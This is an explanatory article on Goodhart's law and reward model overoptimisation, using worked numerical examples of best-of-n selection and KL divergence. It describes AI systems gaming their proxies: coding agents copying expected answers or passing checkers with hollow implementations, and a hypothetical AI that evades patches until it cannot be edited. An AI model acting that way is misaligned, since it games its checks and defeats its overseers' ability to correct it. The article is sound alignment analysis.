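# Whether optimising a fixed objective more strongly changes its consequences

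## What does it mean to pursue the same objective more strongly?

Optimising means looking for the option that scores highest on some measure. A firm does this when it looks for the cheapest supplier, and so does the training process that adjusts a language model until its answers score highly. The measure rarely captures everything that matters. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can write it down or measure it. The proxy objective, or proxy, is the score that the optimiser actually raises. The same proxy can serve the designer well when the optimiser pursues it mildly and badly when the optimiser pursues it hard.

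*Don't over-optimize things*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of Bob, who is planning a journey for Alice and wants it to take as little time as possible. If the driver speeds to the helipad, the trip takes 57 minutes. If the helicopter instead uses the nearest open land, with hired guards to clear it if the owners refuse, the trip should take under 55. Eventually Bob considers a private jet that takes off from the street outside, and a skydiving instructor to jump with Alice onto the hotel roof. Travel time is a proxy for the true objective, which presumably includes Alice arriving unhurt, at a reasonable price and without police involvement. Bob's target includes none of these, and it stays the same throughout as he tries harder and considers more options.

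This is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 paper on monetary policy that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the better-known wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The adage leaves out how much pressure causes the breakdown and how bad the consequences are.

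### Where AI systems get their proxies

In reinforcement learning, a system produces an output and receives a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters to make outputs that earned a high reward more likely. The system's policy is the probability with which it produces each possible output.

The reward is easy to define for a board game, but nobody has a formula for "give a helpful answer", and paying people to mark millions of answers costs too much. Developers therefore collect a smaller set of human judgements, typically of the form "answer A is better than answer B", and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the standard method, in which the reward model gives each answer a single score and the difference between two scores determines the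 predicted chance that a person prefers one to the other. If the scores are equal, that chance is 50%; if one answer scores a point higher, the chance that a person prefers it is about 73%. Some developers replace the human judges with another AI model. Others, mostly in mathematics and programming, use an automatic checker, such as a suite of software tests, which tests only the final result and not how the system reached it.

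The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against treating the training of a policy against a reward model as ordinary training with a different formula, because the policy learns from samples of its own current behaviour. As training changes that behaviour, the reward model scores answers that are less and less like the ones it was trained on.

Keeping the objective fixed means leaving the reward model, judge or checker unchanged while optimisation increases. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, separates a policy adapting to an unchanged evaluator from the case in which developers repair the evaluator and the policy then adapts to the repair. In the second case the evaluator and the amount of optimisation both change, so a worse result is weak evidence about the effect of optimisation strength alone.

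### Ways of pushing harder

Optimisation strength is how far a process moves outcomes towards high proxy scores, compared with what would have happened without it. Someone can increase it without changing the proxy by drawing more candidates, training for more steps, searching for longer, using a more capable system, or widening the option set (the actions, plans or outputs that the optimiser can find and carry out). These are different changes, though people often talk about them as if they were the same.

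Drawing more candidates raises the chance of getting a rare output but leaves the underlying system unchanged, so every output is one it could have produced anyway. Suppose one answer in a thousand fools the scorer. Four draws will include such an answer 0.4% of the time, and a thousand draws will include one 63% of the time. Training, by contrast, changes the system itself. Each step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so behaviour that was once extremely rare can become standard, and it persists into every later use.

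A longer search builds each attempt on the last, as Bob's did, and can arrive at plans that no single draw would produce. Greater capability improves the attempts, which could help or harm the true objective, because a better programmer is better both at spotting holes in the tests and at writing the program. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared only two sizes of language model, but found that the larger one did not exploit its reward model noticeably more.

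Widening the option set differs from the other ways of pursuing an objective more strongly. If a coding agent gains access to the folder that holds the expected answers, copying them becomes the best-scoring plan, even though the agent is maximising the same score and may have had no extra training. Wahi argues that a change like this belongs to the environment, and that anyone comparing methods should report it as part of the intervention. For an ideal optimiser, adding options can never lower the best achievable proxy score, because all the old options are still there, but the plan it chooses may do worse on the true objective.

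### Counting strength in nats

The easiest method to analyse is best-of-n, which draws n candidates from the base policy (the system before anyone optimises it against the proxy) and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post, sets out the mathematics. Although simple, best-of-n can compete with reinforcement learning. With WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat the version trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps partly because the model could visit many more websites over 64 attempts.

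To say how much optimisation a given n amounts to, OpenAI uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the new policy π and the base policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, averaged over the outputs that the new policy produces. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. If the new policy amounts to sampling from the base policy until an output lands in some chosen set, the divergence is minus the logarithm of that set's base probability. Sampling until an output lands in the top quarter therefore gives a divergence of log 4, or 1.39 nats. A divergence of ten nats corresponds to a set that the base policy's outputs land in about once in 22,000 tries.

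Best-of-4 is a softer demand than "top quarter", since the best of four draws sometimes falls outside it. The exact cost comes from looking at ranks. Give each output its percentile u under the proxy, between 0 and 1. One random draw has a uniform percentile, while the best of n has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. Putting that density into the definition gives log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that average is −1/n. Hence

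KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 4 this is 1.39 − 0.75 = 0.64 nats. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9, and for n = 60,000 it is 10.0, so sixty times as many samples add only about four nats. In settings such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically take reinforcement learning to around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Matching that with best-of-n would take about 60,000 answers to every question.

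A single pool of N samples is enough to estimate the result of best-of-n for every n up to N. If the samples are ranked from worst to best by proxy score, the sample of rank k has the highest proxy score in C(k − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible groups of size n, where C counts combinations. Averaging the true scores, with each sample weighted by the share of groups it wins, estimates the average true score under best-of-n.

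The formula assumes that each output is so improbable that the same one rarely turns up twice among the n draws, an assumption many papers left unstated. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a fair coin toss with heads as the preferred result. Best-of-4 then gives heads 15 times in 16, a divergence of 0.46 nats, where the formula gives 0.64. However large n becomes, the true figure never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, because selection can do no more once heads is certain. The formula is close to exact when its assumption holds, as it normally does for paragraphs of text but not for one-word answers.

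### Why nats do not compare across methods

Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimisation pressure across methods, which would mean counting 5 nats of training and 5 nats of selection as equal pressure. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, and also to produce the same damage.

KL counts every change in behaviour, whether or not it affects the score. Suppose a model makes ten independent stylistic choices in each answer, each a coin toss between two spellings, and the proxy score doesn't depend on spelling. Forcing all ten choices one way gives a KL of 6.9 nats, more than best-of-1,000, without changing the proxy score. A small shift can also exploit a flaw in the proxy more than a large one does. Wahi constructs a case with three equally likely outputs, all truly worthless, where the proxy mistakenly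 gives one of them a point. Shifting the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15%, with the overrated output at 15%, gives a KL of 0.280 nats and makes the mistake matter less. Raising the overrated output from 33% to 40% by making one other output less likely gives a KL of 0.013 nats, about a twentieth as much, but makes the mistake matter more.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if proxy scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. This is possible because extreme scores are already common enough that making them slightly more common barely increases the divergence.

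Within a single method, KL still gives smooth, repeatable curves. It also limits how much the average gap between proxy and true score can widen. If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, the average gap changes by at most M times the square root of half the KL. At 0.02 nats, that limit is a tenth of M. At 2 nats, roughly best-of-19, it is M, which the change could never exceed anyway. For comparisons between methods, Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score was a better measure, and their two methods looked much more alike when plotted against it.

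### Four possible results

When the proxy goes up, the true objective can rise, fall or stay the same, and most disagreement about Goodhart's law is over which to expect.

In a shortfall, the true objective still improves, but by less than the proxy suggests. In a plateau, the proxy keeps rising while the true objective stops improving. Wahi reports a plateau in a working system. A revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the quality of explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not change. In a reversal, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation, the proxy keeps rising while the true objective gets worse. In a catastrophe, the result is far worse than if nobody had used the system.

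One proxy can produce several of these in turn. Wahi specifies a toy system with five possible outputs. The best output has a true value of 0.9 and appears 16% of the time. The rarest has a true value of 0.1 and appears 0.5% of the time, but it gets the highest proxy score, 1.0. Applying best-of-n to those values gives the following averages.

| Candidates (n) | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
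| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Up to n = 8 there is only a shortfall. The true score is nearly flat around its peak, then reverses. At n = 16 the system is past its best but still twice as good as with no selection, and at n = 100 it is slightly worse than with no selection. "Reversal" can therefore mean anything from a small drop from the peak to a result below the starting point, so it helps to check which one an author means.

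The result depends on the method of optimisation as well as its strength. On the same toy system, Wahi tried a restricted form of optimisation, a stand-in for rewriting a prompt within limits. At full strength it ended with a true score of 0.60, because it couldn't concentrate on the rare bad output. With a second proxy, whose largest error was on the most common output, the restricted method ended with a true score of only 0.04.

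Catastrophe needs a different benchmark from the other three because it is judged against a world without the system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalises this by setting the threshold for catastrophe at or below the value the designer has before deploying any AI, but above the value expected from competent pursuit of an objective unrelated to the designer's. The paper gives the example of a coding agent for an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, the utility company still has the grid as people run it today, and an agent would need competence to make the outcome much worse than that.

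### The same words in other senses

Terminology varies across the literature. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic Goodhart" to mean that extreme optimisation leaves the true objective no better than under the base policy, which in the terms above is a plateau or a reversal back to the starting level. A reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the online post that grew into their paper, objected that ending up where you began isn't very bad, and that an AI company might take the result as reassurance. The reply was that the word echoes "catastrophic forgetting", the machine-learning term for a model losing one skill completely while learning another, and was never meant to suggest a global disaster. The reply also included the caveat that for a superintelligent system the starting point might itself amount to putting the world in a random state.

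Papers use "weak" and "strong" even less consistently. For El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), Goodhart's law is weak when further optimisation is useless to the true goal and strong when it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, use "strong" only when the goal is driven to its minimum, and "weak" when its average stays below some level short of the maximum. They add "benign" for a proxy that loses its correlation with the goal among the highest scorers while the goal keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had called this last case, with normally distributed errors, a "very weak" law. *When is Goodhart catastrophic* uses "weak Goodhart" to mean only a shortfall.

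## Why can weak optimisation hide a flaw that strong optimisation exposes?

A proxy can give an option a badly wrong score and do almost no harm, as long as the system rarely picks that option. Stronger optimisation makes the system pick the highest-scoring option more often. If that option is the one with the wrong score, a flaw that had almost no effect under weak optimisation can determine the result.

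### One bad answer in fifty

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) gives a simple numerical example. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt. It gives a good answer (true value 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time, and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The proxy is 60% true value and 40% an irrelevant feature that the human judges happened to reward. The bad answer has a lot of this feature, so it gets the highest proxy score, 0.64, compared with 0.62 for the good answer and 0.48 for the mediocre one.

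On the model's ordinary output, this proxy looks excellent. Its correlation with true value is 0.88, because the good and mediocre answers make up 98% of the output and the proxy ranks them correctly. Someone who read 20 random answers would have a two-in-three chance of not seeing the bad one.

Now apply best-of-n. The bad answer wins whenever it turns up at all, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

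| Candidates (n) | Good answer wins | Mediocre answer wins | Bad answer wins | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

With four candidates, selection mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones, and the true value reaches its peak. Beyond four, almost no mediocre answers are left to replace, so further selection mostly replaces good answers with bad ones. At 19 candidates, the true value is lower than it would be with no selection, even though the proxy score has kept rising.

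The proxy has the same flaw under weak and strong optimisation, but the flaw has a larger effect when optimisation is strong. If the proxy had ranked the bad answer last, best-of-4 would average 0.880 instead of 0.844, a difference of about 0.04, and best-of-100 would average 0.900 instead of 0.466, a difference of about 0.43.

Gans considers training, where the developer maximises the proxy score minus λ times the KL divergence from the base policy, so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(proxy score/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to one. With these numbers, as λ shrinks, the average true value rises to about 0.86 and then falls, dropping below its starting point when λ is about 0.008 and ending at 0.4.

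This harm depends on the bad answer having the highest proxy score. If it scored 0.61 instead of 0.64, the proxy would still rate it far above the mediocre answer, which is a serious mistake. But the good answer would score higher, so drawing more candidates would always help, with the true value approaching 0.9. A proxy can therefore be imperfect without making strong optimisation harmful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on civilisational risk, notes that a positive correlation between proxy and target doesn't establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target. It also notes that the known ways for proxies to fail don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful under stronger optimisation.

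### How selection magnifies small differences

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant gives two examples of optimisation making negligible quantities decisive. One uses numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single draw has about a 0.003% chance of exceeding 4 (Garrabrant's figure of 0.006% also counts numbers below −4). The largest of 10,000 draws exceeds 4 about 27% of the time, and the largest of a million almost certainly does. Ignoring numbers above 4 is therefore reasonable for a single draw, but not when selecting the largest of many.

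His other example compares two nearly identical targets. An optimiser draws some numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps the one furthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner usually lies near one end or the other, and it is above 0.499 51% of the time. If the target is 0.501 instead, the winner is above it 49% of the time. An experimenter would need roughly ten thousand trials of each to tell the two targets apart reliably. With a thousand draws, the shares are 93% and 7%. With a million, the winner is practically certain to be near 1 under the first target and near 0 under the second.

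A small error in the objective can move the outcome to the opposite end of the range with little loss. Suppose the designer wanted the number furthest from 0.501 but used 0.499 by mistake. Strong selection then delivers a number close to 1 instead of one close to 0. Its distance from 0.501 is about 0.499, when the best possible distance was 0.501, so the designer loses only about 0.002. A flipped choice does damage only when the two options differ in some way that the proxy leaves out. In Gans's example, the good and bad answers differ by 0.02 on the proxy but by 0.5 in true value.

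Garrabrant concludes that strong optimisation calls for a mathematician's precision. Experiments are good at telling a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, but the difference between 99.99% and 100% starts to matter once a powerful search is looking for exceptions. A good objection is that an exception matters only if it scores well. Engineers leave gravitational waves out of their calculations for rockets, and optimising a rocket's design more strongly won't make that omission a problem, because no feasible design gains anything from it. Whether rare exceptions dominate the result therefore depends on which options score highest in the particular problem.

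### Options the weak system does not have

Gans's bad answer was available from the beginning, so a patient tester could have found it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, worries more about options that a weak system doesn't have at all. He set out much of his thinking on the website Arbital, where *Context disaster* defines its title as the case in which an AI looks reliably beneficial during development but stops being so once it becomes smarter or gains new options.

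Let V be the true objective, scaled so that 0 is the value of never running the AI. Let U be the objective that the AI actually pursues. While it is weak it chooses from a set of plans Π₁, and later from a wider set Π₂. A context disaster of the simplest kind occurs when

π₁ = the plan in Π₁ with the highest expected U, and E[V | π₁] > 0

π₂ = the plan in Π₂ with the highest expected U, and E[V | π₂] < 0

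where E stands for expected value. U is the same in both lines, and nobody is deceiving anybody: the programmers and the AI both expect π₁ to turn out well. (An AI that deliberately behaves well until it is strong is a separate case.)

The standard example is an early published proposal to convey an AI's goal by showing it pictures of smiling faces. A weak AI that maximises smiles can produce them only by doing its job well and pleasing its users. A stronger one could give people heroin, or stretch their mouths with steel fingers. An extremely powerful one could convert all matter within reach into microscopic smiley faces. At each stage the AI picks the available plan that yields the most smiles.

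The same thing can happen to Gans's language model. Suppose the bad answer requires a tool that the model doesn't yet have, so it gives only the good and mediocre answers, half the time each. Best-of-10 then picks the good answer 99.9% of the time, and using more candidates raises that further. If the developer adds the tool and the optimiser is strong, the true value drops from 0.9 to 0.4, which the developer couldn't have predicted from the earlier results.

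The two lines of the formula define the failure but don't show how likely it is. Yudkowsky relies on several further claims for that. One is that selecting for the highest U also selects for places where U overestimates V. This effect is related to the "optimiser's curse" in decision theory, and it gets worse as the set of options grows. Another is that human values are complicated, and that only a small region of what a very capable system could bring about is good by those values. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* compares hoping that a simple U will peak in that region with hoping to find a 1,000-byte program that prints an approximate *Hamlet*.

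An unforeseen maximum has the same formula as a context disaster, but the narrow set Π₁ contains the options that the programmer thought of, instead of the options that the AI had during development. An unforeseen maximum can therefore arise before anyone has built or tested anything. For example, at a 2009 conference, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its progress in compressing its sensory data. A scientist who discovers a law can describe many observations briefly, and Schmidhuber thought the goal would lead an AI to science and art. During questions, Yudkowsky suggested that the AI would do better by building a device that encrypts a monotonous stream of ones and zeros and later reveals the key. The stream looks random and won't compress until the AI gets the key, which lets it compress the whole stream to almost nothing. The AI can repeat this indefinitely.

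Nobody ran this experiment, so it is evidence about people more than about machines. A distinguished researcher had considered his objective carefully enough to present it in public, but he had missed a plan that someone in the audience found within minutes. According to Arbital, people who imagine ways of achieving a goal search for good and normal ones, so they don't think of the encryption device. A machine that ranks plans by compression alone does not favour good and normal plans in this way.

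Yudkowsky also argues that a function's largest values often occur at the edge of the range of possible inputs, which he calls edge instantiation. For example, a fixed amount of matter makes the most smiley faces when each face is as small as the definition allows. Ordinary human smiles are in the middle of the range, so they don't give the highest score even if they count as smiley faces. More generally, a maximiser will push anything the score leaves out as far as it can go if doing so raises the score. This happened to Alice's safety and comfort when Bob planned her journey.

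The maximum lies at an extreme only when the score leaves out some drawback of going that far. A shop that maximises its revenue doesn't set an infinite price, because customers would leave and its revenue would fall.

A flaw can also surface without any new options. Arbital describes an AI that makes decisions by weighing possible explanations of the world, giving less weight to more complicated ones. At first it considers only ordinary explanations and behaves sensibly. When it computes for longer, with the same objective and way of reasoning, it reaches exotic explanations in which its actions affect unimaginably many people. These explanations are very improbable, but the effects they predict are so large that they come to dominate its decisions.

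### Why not fix each flaw as it appears?

An obvious response to the heroin plan is to forbid heroin. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes a team that tries this with an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. Once it is smart enough to think of heroin, the programmers subtract 100 points for giving heroin to humans, and it turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the prohibited list, and it plans research into a drug that isn't on the list. They penalise it for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so. They extend the rule to all machines, and it plans to pay people instead. They forbid all involuntary drugging, with an exception for good psychiatric care, and it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. After one more patch, the AI goes back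 to helping landladies. It keeps improving until nobody can edit it against its will, and then finds that it could alter human brains to produce their own opiates.

Each patch changes the objective, so the AI in this story pursues a fixed objective more strongly only between patches. The programmers fix whatever flaw the AI has found at its current strength, see good behaviour, and leave the patched objective in place while the AI gets stronger. When a penalty rules out the best-scoring plan, the next best is usually a similar plan that scores well for the same reason but falls just outside the penalty's wording.

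Arbital lists three conditions for this to keep happening. Something must search for high-scoring plans, the domain must be too complicated for anyone to list every relevant alternative, and the designers must lack an exact definition of success. Noughts and crosses fails the second condition. If a player must avoid the centre square, anyone can check that none of the other eight is equivalent to it. Chess is too large to check this way, but it fails the third condition because its rules define checkmate exactly, so a programmer doesn't have to keep patching the program's definition of winning.

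When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, businesses often move to one that barely complies. A comment under the online post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes similar behaviour in Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, a rule change blocked Eurisko's strategy and it found a similar one that the new rules allowed.

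One question in the post is whether an AI could learn the general idea behind a set of patches. Given enough examples, it might infer restrictions that nobody had mentioned, such as a ban on imprisoning small children. But it might instead learn to manipulate the person supplying the examples. Yudkowsky is also pessimistic about examples because a single word can describe a very complicated category. The set of poisonous molecules, for instance, has such a complicated shape that a few labelled samples won't trace its boundary. He thinks "do this, but not in a bad way" is complex in the same way. A learned objective can capture far more of that complexity than a list of penalties, but according to Arbital, this alone is no reason to worry less about where the objective's maximum lies.

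Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that he basically agreed but drew a different lesson. He thought a system that maximises a stated goal minus a few improvised penalties was "totally doomed", so he expected sensible developers to build something else. Yudkowsky answered that their real disagreement was probably about whether advanced AI systems would search a wide range of options for the maximum of anything. Yudkowsky thought they would. If Christiano is right, the happiness story is a sound argument against a design that competent developers won't use.

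### Four ways for a proxy to come apart

The examples so far involve different kinds of failure, which don't all depend on optimisation strength in the same way. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of failure, building on Garrabrant's 2017 post *Goodhart Taxonomy*.

*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest kind. If a proxy equals the true value plus random noise, the highest scorers tend to be both good and lucky. Height helps in basketball, but the best player in Garrabrant's example is only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good. The highest scores overstate the true value at every level of optimisation, and they overstate it more as selection gets harsher. With normally distributed noise, though, the highest scorer is still the best bet, and harsher selection keeps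 improving the true value. If true value and noise vary equally, an option that scores 2 points above average is about 1 point better than average, and one that scores 4 points above is about 2 points better.

*Extremal* Goodhart is the variant that depends most on the strength of optimisation. Very high scores may occur only in circumstances unlike those in which people saw the proxy work. A coach who picks the tallest of ten people will do fairly well, but the tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes. The designer may have used a simplified formula that is accurate only in the usual range, like a straight line fitted to a short piece of a curve. Or the relationship between the proxy and the goal may change, as when the wind exceeds what an instrument can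 measure and the readings come out too low.

Garrabrant gives a mathematical example in which the proxy and the true value are correlated and follow a bell curve, but the only possible points lie within a disc around the centre. Drawing more points and keeping the one with the highest proxy score at first improves both the proxy score and the true value. With enough draws, the selected point approaches the point on the disc's edge with the highest proxy score, where the true value is exactly average. The benefit of selection then disappears, though in this example the result never becomes worse than a random draw.

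According to Wang and colleagues, when a reward model fails in this way, features that merely tend to accompany quality come to dominate the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones. Someone who knows how noisy a score is can use Bayes' rule to adjust high scores downward, but that correction assumes the old relationship between score and quality still holds. Gans's example is extremal because his proxy ranks answers correctly up to a score of 0.62 and fails just above it.

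*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the true objective. Gao and colleagues suggest that longer answers might be better only because informative answers tend to be long. If so, padding an answer makes it longer but no better. Garrabrant's test for this mechanism is whether the problem goes away when the optimiser only chooses among things that already exist. Choosing the longest of several natural answers will still tend to find an informative one. How the optimiser raises the score matters most here, and a weak intervention can fail as completely as a strong one. For example, a teacher who alters a single pupil's mark has taught that pupil nothing. Strength matters when a larger intervention disturbs the system more. A few windmills barely affect the wind, but many in one area can slow it enough to invalidate the wind-speed model the planners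 used.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another party with different goals. According to a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began to breed cobras. The outcome depends on how much the other party stands to gain and how good it is at exploiting the measure, so a regulator who optimises weakly can still run into trouble if the other party is ingenious. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a proxy on purpose, and they warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

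The mechanisms often occur together, and people use the labels differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) uses "regressional" for a coding agent that is told to make a program fast and optimises so hard that the code becomes impossible to maintain. Manheim and Garrabrant would more naturally call that extremal, because the relationship between speed and quality has changed rather than just being noisy. The paper applies the label "extremal" to 2,243 recorded runs in which agents got past the checker with hollow implementations. Those runs show that the proxy failed, but finding a threshold would also require varying how hard the agents optimise.

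### Can tests of a weak system vouch for a strong one?

If weak systems are safe to experiment with, developers could test each one thoroughly and strengthen only those that behave well. The philosopher John Danaher formulated this as the "safety test objection" to predictions of AI catastrophe. According to the objection, rigorously testing an AI in a constrained environment before releasing it should ensure that it poses no threat to human existence.

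Arbital's reply compares an AI with few options and the same AI with many options to two barrels of balls. Drawing balls at random from the first barrel supports statistical conclusions about the next ball from that barrel, but not about the second barrel unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

Testing random outputs provides very little evidence about how a system will perform under strong best-of-n selection, even though the underlying system never changes. Suppose a tester examines 1,000 random outputs and finds nothing wrong. The tester can then be about 95% confident that the rate of bad outputs is below 0.3%. But if 0.3% of outputs are bad and they have the highest proxy scores, best-of-1,000 will choose one of them 95% of the time. To be equally confident that best-of-1,000 goes wrong less than 5% of the time, the tester would need about 60,000 clean outputs.

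Arbital concedes, however, that different barrels can still be similar. It points out that nobody can prove by logic that electrons had the same mass before and after 1 January 2017, yet everyone reasonably assumes they did. A sceptic about testing therefore needs a specific reason to expect a change. Sometimes the tests themselves would reveal one. In Gans's model, the average true value is 0.743 with one candidate, 0.808 with two, 0.844 with four and 0.824 with eight. About a thousand trials at each setting would show the drop at eight clearly, well before the system becomes worse than useless at 19. These tests work because the tester can vary the optimisation strength and measure the true value, and because the weak system can already produce the bad answer. They would not find a bad answer that depends on a tool the system will get next year, although a tester could provide the tool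 before then in a simulation.

Danaher's objection also assumes that developers will act on what they find. Arbital suggests that the fastest projects may not be the careful ones, and that if no available system passes a strict test, somebody will eventually lower the standard.

A broader reason for optimism is that people already optimise against one another. Companies search for gaps in regulations, and lawyers search for gaps in contracts. When a government closes a tax loophole, taxpayers often move to the most similar one still open (the "nearest unblocked strategy"), yet governments still collect taxes. People mostly keep each other in check without a deep theory of human motivation. Perhaps they could continue to do this as AI systems improve, by making corrections at each step.

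The comparison is weaker where one side is far more capable than the other, or where a single failure does great harm. Tax law keeps working despite its loopholes because each one loses a tolerable amount of money and the legislature can close it the following year. In Yudkowsky's happiness story, the last loophole opens after the programmers have lost the ability to edit the AI. The same flaws in a proxy could therefore be manageable in tax law but fatal in the AI's case.

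## When does harder optimisation merely disappoint, and when does it do harm?

Most of the theory treats a proxy score U as the true value V plus an error X, so U = V + X. An option can have a high U because V is high, X is large, or both. Stronger selection raises the score an option needs to be chosen. The effect on the true value depends on how much of the increase comes from V and how much from X. That depends on how common very large errors are, and on whether bad options get them more often than good ones.

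### Bell-curve errors

The mildest case is regressional Goodhart with V and X independent and each following a bell curve with mean zero. If their variances are σ_V² and σ_X², the expected true value of an option with proxy score u is

E[V | U = u] = u × σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

The fraction in this regression formula is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in value. If both variances equal 1, the fraction is one half and proxy scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of best-of-1,000 has an average proxy score of about 4.6 and an average true value of about 2.3.

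Choosing the best of 10 options gives a proxy score of 2.2 and a true value, V, of 1.1. Choosing the best of a million gives 6.9 and 3.4. The gap widens, but V still rises, so the result is only a shortfall however strong the selection. Selecting on V directly would give 3.24 from 1,000 options. Selecting on the noisy proxy gives 71% of that gain, and the percentage is the same with ten options or a million.

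*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this widening gap as a problem for decision analysts, who estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and each estimate is right on average with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the client should expect to be disappointed by that much, although none of the estimates is biased. With 30 such options, the expected disappointment is about 2. Auctions have a similar "winner's curse", because the highest bidder is usually someone who overestimated the item's value.

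The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. If the three true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. If they are three standard deviations apart, the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time and the expected disappointment falls to 0.07. An analyst who usually makes the right choice can therefore still promise far too much, as in the first case. The original paper reported a disappointment of only 0.22 for that case because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007.

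Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy, which starts from a prior belief about how good such options usually are and pulls each estimate towards it. When every estimate is equally noisy, this lowers the client's expectations but doesn't change which option ranks highest, so the client chose the right option and only overestimated how good it would be.

Goodhart's curse is Yudkowsky's term for the tendency of a search for high values of a proxy U to end up where U overestimates the true value V. It combines the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law. The optimiser's curse concerns estimation errors, which better evidence can reduce. According to Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, the combined curse also covers mistakes in defining the target. If programmers define the target as whatever human brains most want, studying brains will help an AI estimate that target more exactly but won't correct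 the definition. *Goodhart's Curse* concedes that nobody had yet worked out convincingly when the curse applies.

### Why the tail of the error matters

Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa tried to supply the missing conditions in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. They model optimisation as keeping only the options whose score U is above some threshold t, and stronger optimisation as raising t. An option with true value v passes if its error is greater than t − v, so a better option can pass with a smaller error. The outcome depends on how large an advantage this gives the better option as t rises.

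Consider two options, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, each scored with a random error. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the better option is 7 times as likely to score above 2 and 110 times as likely to score above 5, so stronger selection makes quality count for more. If the errors instead have a heavy tail, so that the chance of an error above x falls only as x to the power −2.5, the better option is 5.7 times as likely to score above 2 but only 1.3 times as likely to score above 10. Both options need a very large error to score above 10, and one point of real quality hardly reduces the error needed.

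How an option reaches a very high score depends on how rare extreme values and errors are. If value and error both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a total of 6 is about 8,000 times as likely to consist of 3 points of value and 3 of error as of 6 points of error alone. Thomas and Kwa compare this with a heavy-tailed case in which both densities are proportional to exp(−√|x|). There, error alone is nearly three times as likely as an even split at a total of 6, and more than 60 times as likely at a total of 100. The highest scores then come from one very large term, which is almost always the error if the error has the heavier tail.

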